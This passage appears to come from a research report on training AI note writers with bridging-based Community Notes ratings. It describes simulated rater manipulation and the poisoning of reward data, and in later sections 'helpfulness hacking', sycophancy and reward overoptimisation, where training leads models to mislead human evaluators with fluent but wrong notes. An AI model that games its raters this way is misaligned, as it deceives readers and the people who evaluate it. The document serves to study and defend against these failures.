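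The AI notes were about as good as the human ones by the platform's standard, and perhaps a little better. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time, and preferred the AI note in 54.4% of the remaining cases. However, if every post counts equally, the AI note had the higher official score in only 46.4% of pairs, although the timing problem still affects these scores.

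Comparisons across different posts can give the opposite impression. The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of all AI notes reached Helpful status between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Part of this difference must come from the choice of posts, because AI writers work only on posts that users have flagged as misleading, whereas people can write about any post, including ones they consider accurate.

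Raters' tags suggest that fine-tuning could help a prompted writer judge which posts need a note. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, raters marked the note as unnecessary, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the model had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Past ratings contain a lot of information about which posts people think need a note. CN Grok's training is supposed to improve its judgement, which may help it avoid this kind of mistake, but Miller and colleagues don't report how often raters call its notes unnecessary.

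### Collaborative Notes: feedback through suggestions

X has also tried giving the model feedback in words. In February 2026 it launched Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a first draft and contributors suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* quotes Coleman as saying that X might extend this process to other AI writers if it worked well.

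In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, which came to 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. When a contributor with a good writing record flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Raters then score the draft and can add a suggestion, and the system decides whether to write a new version. Each version counts as a new note and starts without ratings. This process changes the note's text, not Grok's weights, so the study is about prompting with human feedback.

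About 40% of the suggestions challenged the draft's main claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note under Community Notes policy. De and colleagues used a Grok model, with a prompt from X's system, to judge which suggestions the next version had adopted. Criticism of sources had the highest adoption rate (37.7%), followed by edits to wording and format (31.3%). The system adopted only 4% of comments that objected to the use of AI and 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement.

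The kinds of suggestions that Grok adopted most often were not always associated with higher scores. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted a suggestion and both versions had a note intercept. The intercept rose by an extra 0.085 when the suggestion challenged the main claim, 0.086 when it concerned policy, and 0.081 when it was an edit. These gains are considerable, given that Helpful status requires an intercept of 0.40. Criticism of sources and requests for more context had no clear effect. Suggestions from people with rater factors above 0.5 or below -0.5 were associated with smaller improvements.

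Later versions scored higher on average than first drafts, but chance could explain some of the increase. The system replaces poorly rated notes more readily than well-rated ones, and a note whose first score was low by bad luck will tend to score higher the next time even if the revision doesn't improve it. Notes with the lowest starting scores did improve most, which is consistent with both chance and real improvement. The study had no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without suggestions, so it can't show how much the human feedback contributed.

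Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Lack of ratings seems to be a major reason. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median AI note had 12 and the median human note had 23. A note effectively needs ten to reach Helpful status. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so an improved draft often needed new raters.

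The raters and the posts also differed. People who rated collaborative notes were further apart politically, which makes agreement harder to reach. Three-quarters of the posts had no other note, perhaps because they were difficult or because few people had seen them. De and colleagues recommend carrying over some information from earlier ratings to the next version of a note, using ratings from people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion had changed.

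Collaborative Notes could eventually provide a kind of training data that ordinary notes don't. Two versions of a note on the same post, with a written reason for the change, are more informative than two unrelated notes with different scores. But the supply is still small. Contributors made roughly 8,500 revisions in three months, and only 285 met the conditions for the score analysis.

### Testing CN Grok against the ordinary model

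X could find out fairly easily whether CN Grok's training works. When drafts from both models pass every filter, the Community Writer normally submits only CN Grok's, but on a random 10% of posts it may submit both. It submitted notes about 40,000 times in June, which could have produced up to 4,000 pairs. With a success rate of about 9%, that many pairs would detect a difference of roughly two percentage points. Miller and colleagues report no results from these pairs. They acknowledge that their comparison of writing techniques is limited and say they are working on a better method.

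Even these pairs would give an incomplete answer. They include only drafts that passed the filters, so the comparison would miss the benefit of training if it mainly helps CN Grok get more drafts through them. The models also have different prompts, and CN Grok's contains a list of sources that users have suggested. A cleaner test would give both models the same prompt and assign each post to one of them at random before drafting. Every assigned post would count in the result, including those where the model declined, a filter rejected the draft or the program later deleted the note.

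If CN Grok won such a test, X would know that fine-tuning on Community Notes data helps. To learn whether bridging helps, it would also need to train a third model the same way on the same ratings, but with each note's average rating in place of its bridging score.

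## Manipulation of the score by raters

Anyone who can rate notes can try to manipulate the scores, and a model trained on those scores would learn from the result. Bridging protects well against a crowd from one side of a dispute, but much less against people who fake their viewpoint or only want to block notes. Both tactics are easier when few people rate. Researchers have measured these weaknesses in Community Notes, whose code and ratings are public.

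### A campaign from one side

Suppose 200 people have rated a note. Of the 100 with a rater factor of 1, 80 call the note helpful, but only 20 of the 100 with a factor of −1 do. Then 200 more accounts all call it helpful. The table assumes, as before, that μ is 0.5 and everyone is equally lenient, and it ignores the penalties.

| Ratings | Share of "helpful" ratings | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
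| Before the campaign | 50% | 0.00 |
| All 200 new accounts on the side that likes the note | 75% | 0.07 |
| 100 new accounts on each side | 75% | 0.25 |

In the second row, the average on the favourable side rises from 0.80 to 0.93, while the other side's stays at 0.20. The algorithm attributes most of the extra approval to the note factor, which represents the note's appeal to one side. More accounts of the same kind would achieve little, because the average can't exceed 1, which keeps the intercept from passing 0.10. Under Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", 425 such accounts would have been enough.

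This protection ends if half of the accounts appear to belong to the side that dislikes the note. In the third row, the same number of accounts raises the intercept more than three times as far.

Balancing the sides also gives each rater on the smaller side more influence than a majority vote would. Suppose a consultation has groups of 200 and 20 people, and 60% of each group approve of a statement. Five impostors then join the smaller group and disapprove. Overall approval falls only to 59%. Approval in the smaller group falls to 48%, which becomes the max-min score, and the product of the two groups' approval rates falls from 0.36 to 0.29. Remesh participants report their own age, religion or party, so an impostor may only need to give a false answer. On Polis, impostors would have to vote like the group they wanted to join.

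### Accounts that pose as opponents

Community Notes infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so a group can try to build rating histories that place its accounts on both sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), whose team included members of X's Community Notes staff, simulated this in *Gaming Consensus*. They took the public data up to January 2025, which had 126.9 million ratings, and added 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes in a pattern meant to give the account a chosen position. The algorithm gave these accounts viewpoint factors from −0.4 to 0.4.

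The researchers then calculated, for notes less than two weeks old, how many extra ratings from such accounts would lift each note over the 0.40 threshold. Among notes with an intercept below the median of 0.24, 7.0% needed fewer than ten. The paper's headline figure is 10.7%, but that assumes accounts can reach any factor from −1 to 1, and the simulated accounts reached only a narrower range. Within that narrower range, 27.2% of all notes below the threshold needed fewer than ten ratings. No note with an intercept below −0.05 could be lifted over the threshold with so few, so the risk of manipulation is mainly for notes that already have some support.

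Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten such ratings would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers at $3 a month. X requires a verified number from a trusted carrier and an account at least six months old. These rules make fake accounts slower and more expensive to create, but they don't prove that each account belongs to a different person. Stricter identity checks would help but would also exclude some honest contributors.

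X has other defences that the simulation left out. A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line, but a group with accounts on both sides can easily meet that condition. More usefully, X looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and see which notes change. An attacker would need to reuse accounts to keep costs down, and this defence makes reusing them risky.

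The newest defence came out of this research. X asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and recalculates its score from their ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, the note can't become Helpful. An attacker therefore can't be sure that its accounts will count. If X sampled 1% of contributors, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, according to Selvam and colleagues' cost model, which is not based on observed attacks.

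Their analysis also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The score is the note intercept, which is the height of a fitted line where the rater factor is zero. Suppose nearly everyone who rated a note has a factor close to −0.5 and liked it. If someone at −1 then rates it unhelpful, the line tilts upward from left to right, and its height at zero rises. A developer can avoid this flaw by using a simulated jury whose factors average zero, because lowering any juror's rating then lowers the score.

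### Blocking notes

A group that wants to keep a note hidden has an easier task. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, simulated attacks on 10,000 published and 10,000 pending notes, using a reconstruction of the core algorithm. Each account in an attack added one rating. These are the results for established accounts:

| Accounts in the attack | Pending notes promoted | Published notes removed |
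|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| Up to 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| Up to 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| Up to 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Published notes are fragile because most of them only just qualify. Their median intercept in the reconstruction was 0.416, so a small drop would take a typical note below 0.40. The exact percentages are uncertain because the version used for these attacks passed only about 60% of the notes that X's core algorithm had published. X also lets a note fall slightly below the threshold before removing it, and its other models can keep a note visible. But the gap between the two columns is so large that blocking is very probably easier than promotion when only a few accounts take part.

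Opponents can also keep a note hidden by not rating it. Laprevotte calculates that, with X's current settings, the penalty on the note intercept has the same effect as about nine additional ratings with an adjusted value of zero. A note whose adjusted ratings average 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach an intercept of 0.40. Of 529,847 pending notes that met every other condition, about a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the older notes in this position, 44% received no further ratings from eligible contributors after the first day. Most of them were probably overlooked, but opponents who deliberately withhold ratings can produce the same outcome without leaving suspicious ratings for X to detect.

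The random-sample check doesn't solve this problem. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can stop a note from becoming Helpful but can't restore one that a campaign has voted down.

Laprevotte proposes an additional route to publication. A note would qualify if its support was at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as those of five notes that X had already published. The comparison covers eight measures, four for each side of the line, including the number of raters far from the centre. The note must still qualify if one hypothetical rating with the maximum opposing weight is added. Adding this rule to the core algorithm cut the share of published notes that one established account could remove from 24.4% to 5.6%. However, it raised the share of pending notes that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. Requiring a note to qualify without its strongest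 supporting rating lowered that share to 11.9%, but nearly halved the number of extra notes the rule published.

### When many raters are biased or hostile

Attacks on single notes leave most of the system intact. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a substantial share of raters misbehave. Nobody knows how helpful real notes are, so the researchers simulated 20,000 notes with known helpfulness and 10,750 raters with known biases. The raters gave about 1.84 million ratings, in a pattern that matched the real data. The researchers then ran X's open-source code on these ratings and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

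The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In a small test where everyone rated every note, it left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistically sparse ratings, it typically missed more than 40%. When raters varied widely in leniency, it missed over 80%. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. Results improved when people mostly rated notes from the opposite side and worsened when they mostly rated notes from their own.

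Truong and colleagues then added raters who marked down notes they recognised as helpful. When these raters acted consistently but independently and made up about 12% of the population, the system published only unhelpful notes. In another test, the hostile raters marked down only helpful notes with one political slant. At about 20% of the population, they suppressed all of those notes and left the others almost unaffected. When the honest raters were also polarised or chose notes by political side, hostile raters making up as little as 5% of the population could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

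The simulated attackers were spread across all the notes. Notes average 92 ratings, so a 20% share means about 18 hostile ratings on each. A group that concentrates on a few notes could supply that many with about 18 accounts. An attack on the whole programme looks difficult, because 5% of the roughly 1.3 million people who have rated notes on X would be 65,000 accounts.

The breakdown happens because raters are judged against outcomes they help determine. The simulation's filter drops raters who often disagree with the final outcomes. It caught most of the hostile raters while they were a small minority, but above about 12%, they changed enough outcomes that their own records looked good. Truong and colleagues modelled only one line of disagreement and left out several of X's safeguards, so 12% is not a prediction for the live system. Any system that measures reliability by agreement with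 its own results would still have this circular dependence.

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that real influence is also concentrated. About 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and the most active tenth are more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers removed the ten most active raters and recalculated every status, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes lost that status. This doesn't show that the ten did anything wrong. The researchers didn't compare the result with removing the same number of ratings at random, and many notes are so close to the threshold that any change would move some of them across it. X also defends against this problem by recalculating intercepts without the most active 0.1% of raters and requiring more ratings for any note that then scores too low.

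### Giving reliable raters more weight

Goyal and colleagues change the scoring model itself, which otherwise gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality once it has removed leniency and viewpoint. The number they add for each rater, ρ(u), acts as a weight. It is 1 by default and higher for people whose ratings track that quality closely. If d(u) is the adjusted rating from rater u, and the model holds everything else fixed, the note intercept becomes

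i(n) = Σ ρ(u) · d(u) / (Σ ρ(u)² + λ)

If λ = 2 and ten honest raters each have an adjusted rating of 0.5, the note scores 0.42. Adding five attackers with adjusted ratings of −0.5 would lower the score to 0.15 if everyone had equal weight. If the attackers each had a weight of 0.48, the score would be 0.29, so the method would undo about half of the damage.

A weight of 0.48 is realistic for crude attacks. Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of 1,000 active raters in the real data. A third of these raters now followed their ideology, a third rated at random, and a third called everything helpful. Their average weight fell to 0.48, while the other raters' average stayed at 1.00.

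Coordinated attackers with good records are harder to stop. In a second test, the researchers formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters. Each group gave "not helpful" ratings to well-regarded notes from the other side, all of which already had at least 200 ratings. Compared with the standard model, the weights reduced the squared change in a note's score by 8% to 39%, so the typical change shrank by only about 4% to 22%.

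The attackers did well because they had earned their weight with honest ratings on other notes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately build a reputation by rating many notes honestly, then use it to manipulate the scores of a few. They add that a coordinated group could shift the quality estimates that determine everyone's reputation. New raters could start with a weight of zero instead of one, which would make attacks harder but slow the scoring of new notes.

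Giving more weight to the raters whose behaviour the model predicts best would make things worse, although statisticians often favour the sources with the smallest errors. Goyal and colleagues show that the most predictable raters tend to be the strongest partisans, because viewpoint alone explains nearly everything they do. This weighting would therefore give more power to the people whom bridging is supposed to keep in check.

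### What a recruited panel changes

A developer who collects ratings for training can check raters' identities, admit each person only once, balance the sides and decide who rates what. Random assignment is especially useful because most of the attacks above depend on choosing a target. Suppose 50 members of a 1,000-person panel are working together, and each answer goes to 20 randomly chosen members. Each answer would get one rating from the group on average, and the group couldn't choose which answers to concentrate on.

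But the 50 raters would still supply 5% of the ratings on every subject, and they could slant them all the same way. A panel is also much smaller than the population that rates notes on X, so reaching 5% takes far fewer people.

Identity checks don't reveal whether people are honest about their views. If a developer inferred panel members' viewpoints from their ratings of ten divisive notes, as in the Supernotes study, someone could pose as a member of the other camp by faking ten answers instead of a long rating history. Paid raters may have no reason to do this when the subject is trivial, but some will if they know that their ratings will shape how a widely used chatbot discusses abortion or immigration.

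### From corrupted ratings to model weights

The effect of an attack on training depends on which data the developer uses. A hostile rating that lowers a note's intercept from 0.416 to 0.39 could reverse the note's status, even though the intercept changes by less than 0.03. A model trained on final statuses would then receive the wrong label, while the error would be small for a model trained on intercepts or individual ratings. Li and colleagues' proposal to predict individual ratings therefore has a security advantage that they don't mention. A simulated jury of fixed size also prevents a campaign from gaining influence just by adding ratings to a note.

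However, predicting ratings does not remove impostors. When an account poses as a right-wing rater, its ratings become examples of how right-wing raters respond. The Supernotes predictor would not distinguish the impostor from a sincere rater with the same viewpoint and leniency.

Attackers could also concentrate on one subject. Suppose a campaign uses accounts on both sides to add 2,000 "helpful" ratings to notes that defend a certain drug. That is only 0.1% of a training set of 2.1 million ratings, the size used for Supernotes. But if those notes had only 3,000 honest ratings, averaging 0.3, the false ones would make up 40% of the ratings on the subject and raise the average to 0.58. The bridging formula wouldn't correct this, because both sides would appear to approve. Fine-tuning could then favour similar claims in new answers about the drug, including answers to questions that no rater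 saw.

Ordinary RLHF is also vulnerable to poisoned feedback. If honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, attackers who always choose B will reverse the learned preference once they supply more than about 29% of the comparisons, and they can do this without posing as anyone else. A bridging reward should therefore be harder to corrupt from one side, but about as easy to corrupt for a group that can convincingly supply ratings from both sides.

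X's AI writer already depends on ratings in ways that attackers might exploit. The Deletion Model that Miller and colleagues describe can act after three ratings, so a few hostile accounts might get a note removed before many others had seen it. The program also uses recent failures to reject new drafts. If a campaign caused some of those failures, the program could start avoiding a subject without any change to CN Grok's weights. Attackers could also suggest changes to Collaborative Notes, which, according to De and colleagues, X can score after only five ratings.

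Truong, Selvam, Goyal, Nudo, Laprevotte and their colleagues measured changes in scores and statuses but did not fine-tune a language model on the altered ratings. A researcher could test whether a bridging reward resists manipulation during training by adding a known number of false ratings on one subject to real data, then training one model on the bridging score and another on the average rating. Comparing both models' answers on that subject with those of models trained on clean data would show how much protection bridging gives.

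Until someone does this, a developer can't assume that human review will catch the problem. In Li and colleagues' proposal, the people who rate the trained model's notes would come from the same pool that supplied the training data. Impostors who had taught the model to favour a claim could also vote for the notes that repeated it.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in a trained model than on X. When X identifies a group of coordinated accounts, it can drop their ratings and recalculate the scores of recent notes. To remove the group's influence from a language model, a developer would have to retrain the rating predictor without those ratings and then repeat the fine-tuning from an earlier version. X also locks each note's status two weeks after the note appears. If it discovers a campaign later, the distorted statuses can stay in the public archive, where the next developer may train on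 them.

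## Whether agreement tracks accuracy when a model optimises for it

The few audits of Community Notes suggest that notes with support across political camps are mostly accurate. A model trained to win such support might not stay accurate, because training favours whatever raises approval on both sides, including mistakes that neither side notices.

### Audits of existing notes

Allen, Desai and colleagues published the best-known audit as a research letter in JAMA in 2024. They examined a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, and they agreed about accuracy 96% of the time before resolving their differences. The reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and one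 note (0.5%) inaccurate. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited sources such as blogs and tabloids.

Vaccines are a favourable subject because the same false claims keep returning and most can be checked against good sources. The audit also reports no comparison with notes that failed to win agreement, so it can't show that bridging explains the notes' accuracy. Laprevotte cites earlier research that offers some broader support. In that research, professional fact-checkers and Birdwatch notes agreed far more often than they disagreed.

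Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, applied a different test to English-language health notes. They had GPT-4.1 check 634 notes with Helpful status and 634 with Not Helpful status to see whether each note's sources were relevant and faithfully represented. Of the Helpful notes, 75% passed both checks. Of the 157 that failed, 68 cited irrelevant material and 89 misrepresented a relevant source. Two human experts reviewed those 89 and found unsupported claims, distorted details, and conclusions broader than the evidence.

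This result is compatible with the 97% figure because a note can be true even if its source doesn't prove it. For example, one post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Raters approved a note correcting this, although the note linked only to general information about heart disease that didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines.

Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. But they didn't vary the fluency of the notes, so the explanation may instead be that raters didn't open the links. The ratings do contain information about accuracy, since 63% of the notes that passed both checks in this balanced sample had Helpful status, compared with 31% of the notes that failed. Training on these statuses would give a model some encouragement to represent sources faithfully, but it would also reward many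 unfaithful notes.

A third set of figures covers posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and on 1.6% of those it judged true. About a fifth of the displayed notes on these posts contradicted Grok's verdict. This share isn't an error rate, because a post can be literally true but misleading. Also, in an earlier study of 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker only 58% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59%).

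Wack and Warren also point out that, under X's rules, notes confirming that a post is accurate can't reach Helpful status. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in this study. A model trained on final statuses would have no examples of successful notes that confirm a true claim, so it could learn to find fault with accurate posts. A developer who trained on individual ratings could include these notes.

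### Audits of AI-written notes

Wu and colleagues also had 15 language models write notes for the same posts and ran the same two checks. When the models did their own web searches, OpenAI's o3 passed on 94% of the posts whose human note was Helpful, while some small models passed on little more than half. In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, three annotators preferred o3's note to the human one 87% of the time. The results show that AI can represent sources well, but these models had not been trained to please Community Notes raters, so we can't conclude that AI would continue to do so under a bridging reward.

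The studies of AI notes on X mostly measure raters' opinions of them. The R Street Institute found that 88.8% of AI notes with a final verdict were rated Helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Miller and colleagues likewise judge X's own AI writer by the status of its notes. Both evaluations count an inaccurate note as a success if raters overlook the error.

The tags in the field test by Li and Bakker are more informative. Independent ratings of the cited websites supported the raters' view that the AI notes had better sources. But raters who criticised a note marked it "incorrect" about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human notes (22.6%). The AI notes seemed better on qualities a reader can see quickly, but perceived accuracy did not clearly improve.

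### Errors that both sides share

To see what bridging can and can't correct, suppose that the approval of a note y in group g has three parts:

a(g, y) = q(y) + s(y) + b(g, y)

Here q(y) is approval the note earns by being accurate, s(y) is approval from both sides for other reasons, such as a confident tone, and b(g, y) is approval that depends on the group's politics. If b is equal and opposite for two groups, the average of their approval rates is q + s. Bridging then removes b but cannot separate q from s.

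The same limit applies to the product and the minimum. Suppose that 80% of both groups approve of a note that repeats a common misconception, while 40% of both approve of a note that corrects it. The false note scores 0.64 by the product and 0.80 by the minimum, while the correction scores 0.16 and 0.40. Any formula that rises with both approval rates will rank the false note higher. Adding raters or balancing the groups doesn't help, because there is no disagreement between the groups that could reveal the error.

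Bridging works better against errors that only one side wants to believe. If a note exaggerates a politician's failings, the politician's supporters have a reason to check it, and their objections lower the score.

However, an accurate note can fail in the same way. DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the vote count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed it. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none received enough agreement. A reward based on those ratings would have given accurate corrections a low score.

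### Helpfulness hacking

A model trained to maximise a helpfulness score that doesn't match accuracy perfectly could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

Raters can judge a note's tone, clarity and named source in seconds, but checking whether the source supports the note can take much longer. Raters do respond to sources. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7% of Helpful English notes but only 1% of Not Helpful ones. Relying on a source's reputation is sensible when people choose sources honestly, but a model could learn to cite a respected source that doesn't support its claim.

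A reward model trained on these ratings learns the same cues. In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, a fine-tuned language model predicted whether English notes were Helpful or Not Helpful with an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. It used the text of the post and the note but not the cited sources. A predictor can therefore score well on past notes without checking facts.

Training then searches for text that scores well on those cues. Suppose 70% of raters on each side approve of an accurate note that contains an awkward qualification. A second version without the qualification is clearer but wrong. Among raters who don't check the source, 85% approve of the second version, and all those who check reject it.

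| Version | Raters who check the source | Approval on each side | Product (Polis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | any share | 70% | 0.49 |
| Wrong but clearer | 10% | 76.5% | 0.59 |
| Wrong but clearer | 30% | 59.5% | 0.35 |

If one rater in ten checks for errors, the wrong version scores higher with raters on both sides, and training favours it. The accurate version scores higher only when more than about 18% of raters check. This deception can arise without anyone intending it, because dropping qualifications only has to gain slightly more reward than the resulting errors lose.

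Experiments outside Community Notes have found this pattern. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on reading questions and programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved of the models' answers more often after training, even though the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The errors weren't political, so balancing the evaluators by party would probably not have removed them.

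Training on human ratings can also teach flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

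A bridging reward should reduce one kind of flattery, since telling conservatives that they are right will usually lower approval among liberals. It would not reduce flattery that everyone likes, such as praising the reader for asking a good question or presenting uncertain evidence as settled.

Persuasion can also conflict with accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Those models argued for one side, whereas a bridging reward requires approval from both, so the effect may differ in size under such a reward. But the models persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, which is also how a convincing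 note works.

### When the simulated jury is wrong

Helpfulness hacking works on real raters. A simulated jury can also make a separate error by predicting approval that real raters would not give. In the example above, real raters would give the wrong version 76.5% approval. The jury might predict 85%, the rate if nobody checked the source, because similarly worded notes in its training data were accurate.

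Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When a system picks the best of n drafts, the true score roughly follows

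R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The true score peaks at d = α / (2β), and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Picking the best of 100 drafts, as in Supernotes, gives a d of only about 1.9. Even there, real raters scored the chosen drafts lower than the jury had predicted, although having few ratings per note may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning can go much further.

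The natural remedy for wrong predictions about raters is to collect fresh human ratings. If people rate every note before readers see it, as Li and colleagues propose and X already requires, many of the jury's mistakes will show up as notes that fail. A developer can also add these ratings to the training data so that the predictor learns from the model's latest writing. But fresh ratings don't correct the raters' own mistakes. In the example, real ratings would only lower the wrong version's approval from 85% to 76.5%, which is still higher than the accurate version's 70%.

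CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two AI notes on X with errors that were easy to check. Raters voted against displaying the first, which said that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. The second claimed that a video of a Boston protest in October 2025 was from 2017. It never reached Helpful status, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on it that has since disappeared. CJR also found that over three-quarters of the notes written since September 2025 had no rating yet, so a false note can stay hidden without anyone noticing the mistake.

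### Checking sources separately

Another remedy is to measure accuracy separately from the bridging score. *GitSearch* (2026), a study of AI-generated notes, had human evaluators judge whether a note was factually correct and whether its sources existed, were reliable and directly supported the note. They judged helpfulness in a separate question. A model could answer some of the same questions during training.

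The way a developer combines the two scores matters. Suppose that C is 1 if a note represents its sources faithfully and 0 if it doesn't, and B is the bridging score. Adding them gives

R = B + w · C

where w is the weight of the source check. In the example, the wrong version has a product of 0.59 and the accurate version 0.49, so with w = 0.05 the wrong version still wins. Multiplying the scores instead, R = B · C, gives an unfaithful note a reward of zero however much people like it. The evaluation in *Better with Experience* (2026) uses the second approach. A health note counts as helpful only if it passes checks on its length, the relevance of its evidence and its faithfulness to that evidence, before a fourth check on whether readers would find it useful.

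X already uses related checks as filters in the Community Writer and Collaborative Notes. De and colleagues report that Collaborative Notes rejects drafts when a language model gives them a low accuracy estimate. Wu and colleagues used their checks to grade finished notes. None of this tests what happens when training rewards a model for passing the checks. The model could then learn to exploit the checker's mistakes as well as the raters'.

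A note can also be faithful to its sources and still mislead if the writer chose them selectively. Checking each citation wouldn't reveal the studies the note left out. To find them, the checker would have to search for evidence against the note, which is closer to what a critic does.

### Helping raters find errors

Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI assistance, though their paper doesn't test the idea. One model would check a note for misrepresented sources, contrary evidence and faulty logic, and another would defend the note. Raters would then judge a structured argument instead of researching the subject themselves. In the earlier example, this could raise the share of raters who learn about the error from 10% to 30%, which would be enough for the accurate version to win.

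Related experiments are encouraging. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to that of Community Notes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims with help from either two AI systems arguing opposite sides or a single AI adviser. Judgements were about 10% more accurate with the debate than with the single adviser. De and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which argumentative AI feedback improved human-written notes, although this helps the writers rather than the raters.

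The critic may miss the same errors as the writer, especially if both come from the same model. It may also help some raters more than others. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people with mainstream views gained more from the debate than sceptics did.

A critic that helps raters on only one side can still be enough for a bridging score to favour the accurate version. Suppose the critic raises the share of raters who learn about the error to 30% on one side but leaves it at 10% on the other. The wrong version then has approval rates of 59.5% and 76.5%. Their product falls to 0.46 and their minimum to 0.595, compared with 0.49 and 0.70 for the accurate version. Their midpoint, which determines the note intercept, falls only to 0.68, just under the accurate version's 0.70. A one-sided critic would therefore help more if the reward were based on the minimum or the product.

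## The objection that the reward favours bland answers and avoids contested topics

Bridging particularly risks rewarding accurate answers that contain little information, because a specific claim may lose approval on one side, while a general remark seldom does. In its strongest form, the objection is that training would have three effects. The model would adopt inoffensive wording and so drop the figures and conclusions that people most need. Many answers would converge on the same style, because that style scores slightly better than the rest. On the subjects that divide people most, no answer would score well, so the model would learn little about them or learn to avoid them.

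Li and colleagues, who proposed RLCF, share much of this worry. They warn that AI-written notes could settle into an "optimally inoffensive" style, which might also devalue the more expressive notes that people write. They think a reward that only maximises the predicted intercept would lead to a "safe, bland optimum". An older, political form of the objection appears in Austin Clyde's 2022 essay *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, which Ovadya and Thorburn cite.

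### Whether inoffensive notes say less

The pressure toward bland wording depends on the formula. Suppose 85% of one camp and 60% of the other approve of a note that includes a figure the second camp dislikes. Without the figure, 74% and 70% would approve. The minimum would rise from 0.60 to 0.70, so max-min bridging strongly favours cutting the figure. The product would hardly change (0.51 to 0.52), and the midpoint that determines the note intercept would fall slightly, from 0.725 to 0.72. RLCF as proposed would therefore keep this figure, but it would drop one that lost more approval on one side than it gained on the other.

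In Li and Bakker's field test, AI notes did well with raters on both sides. The test also provides some evidence about wording, because they compared the text of the AI and human notes and the tags that raters attached.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Words per note | 35.8 | 26.9 |
| Links per note | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| School grade needed to read the note | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Tone, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | −0.28 | −0.09 |
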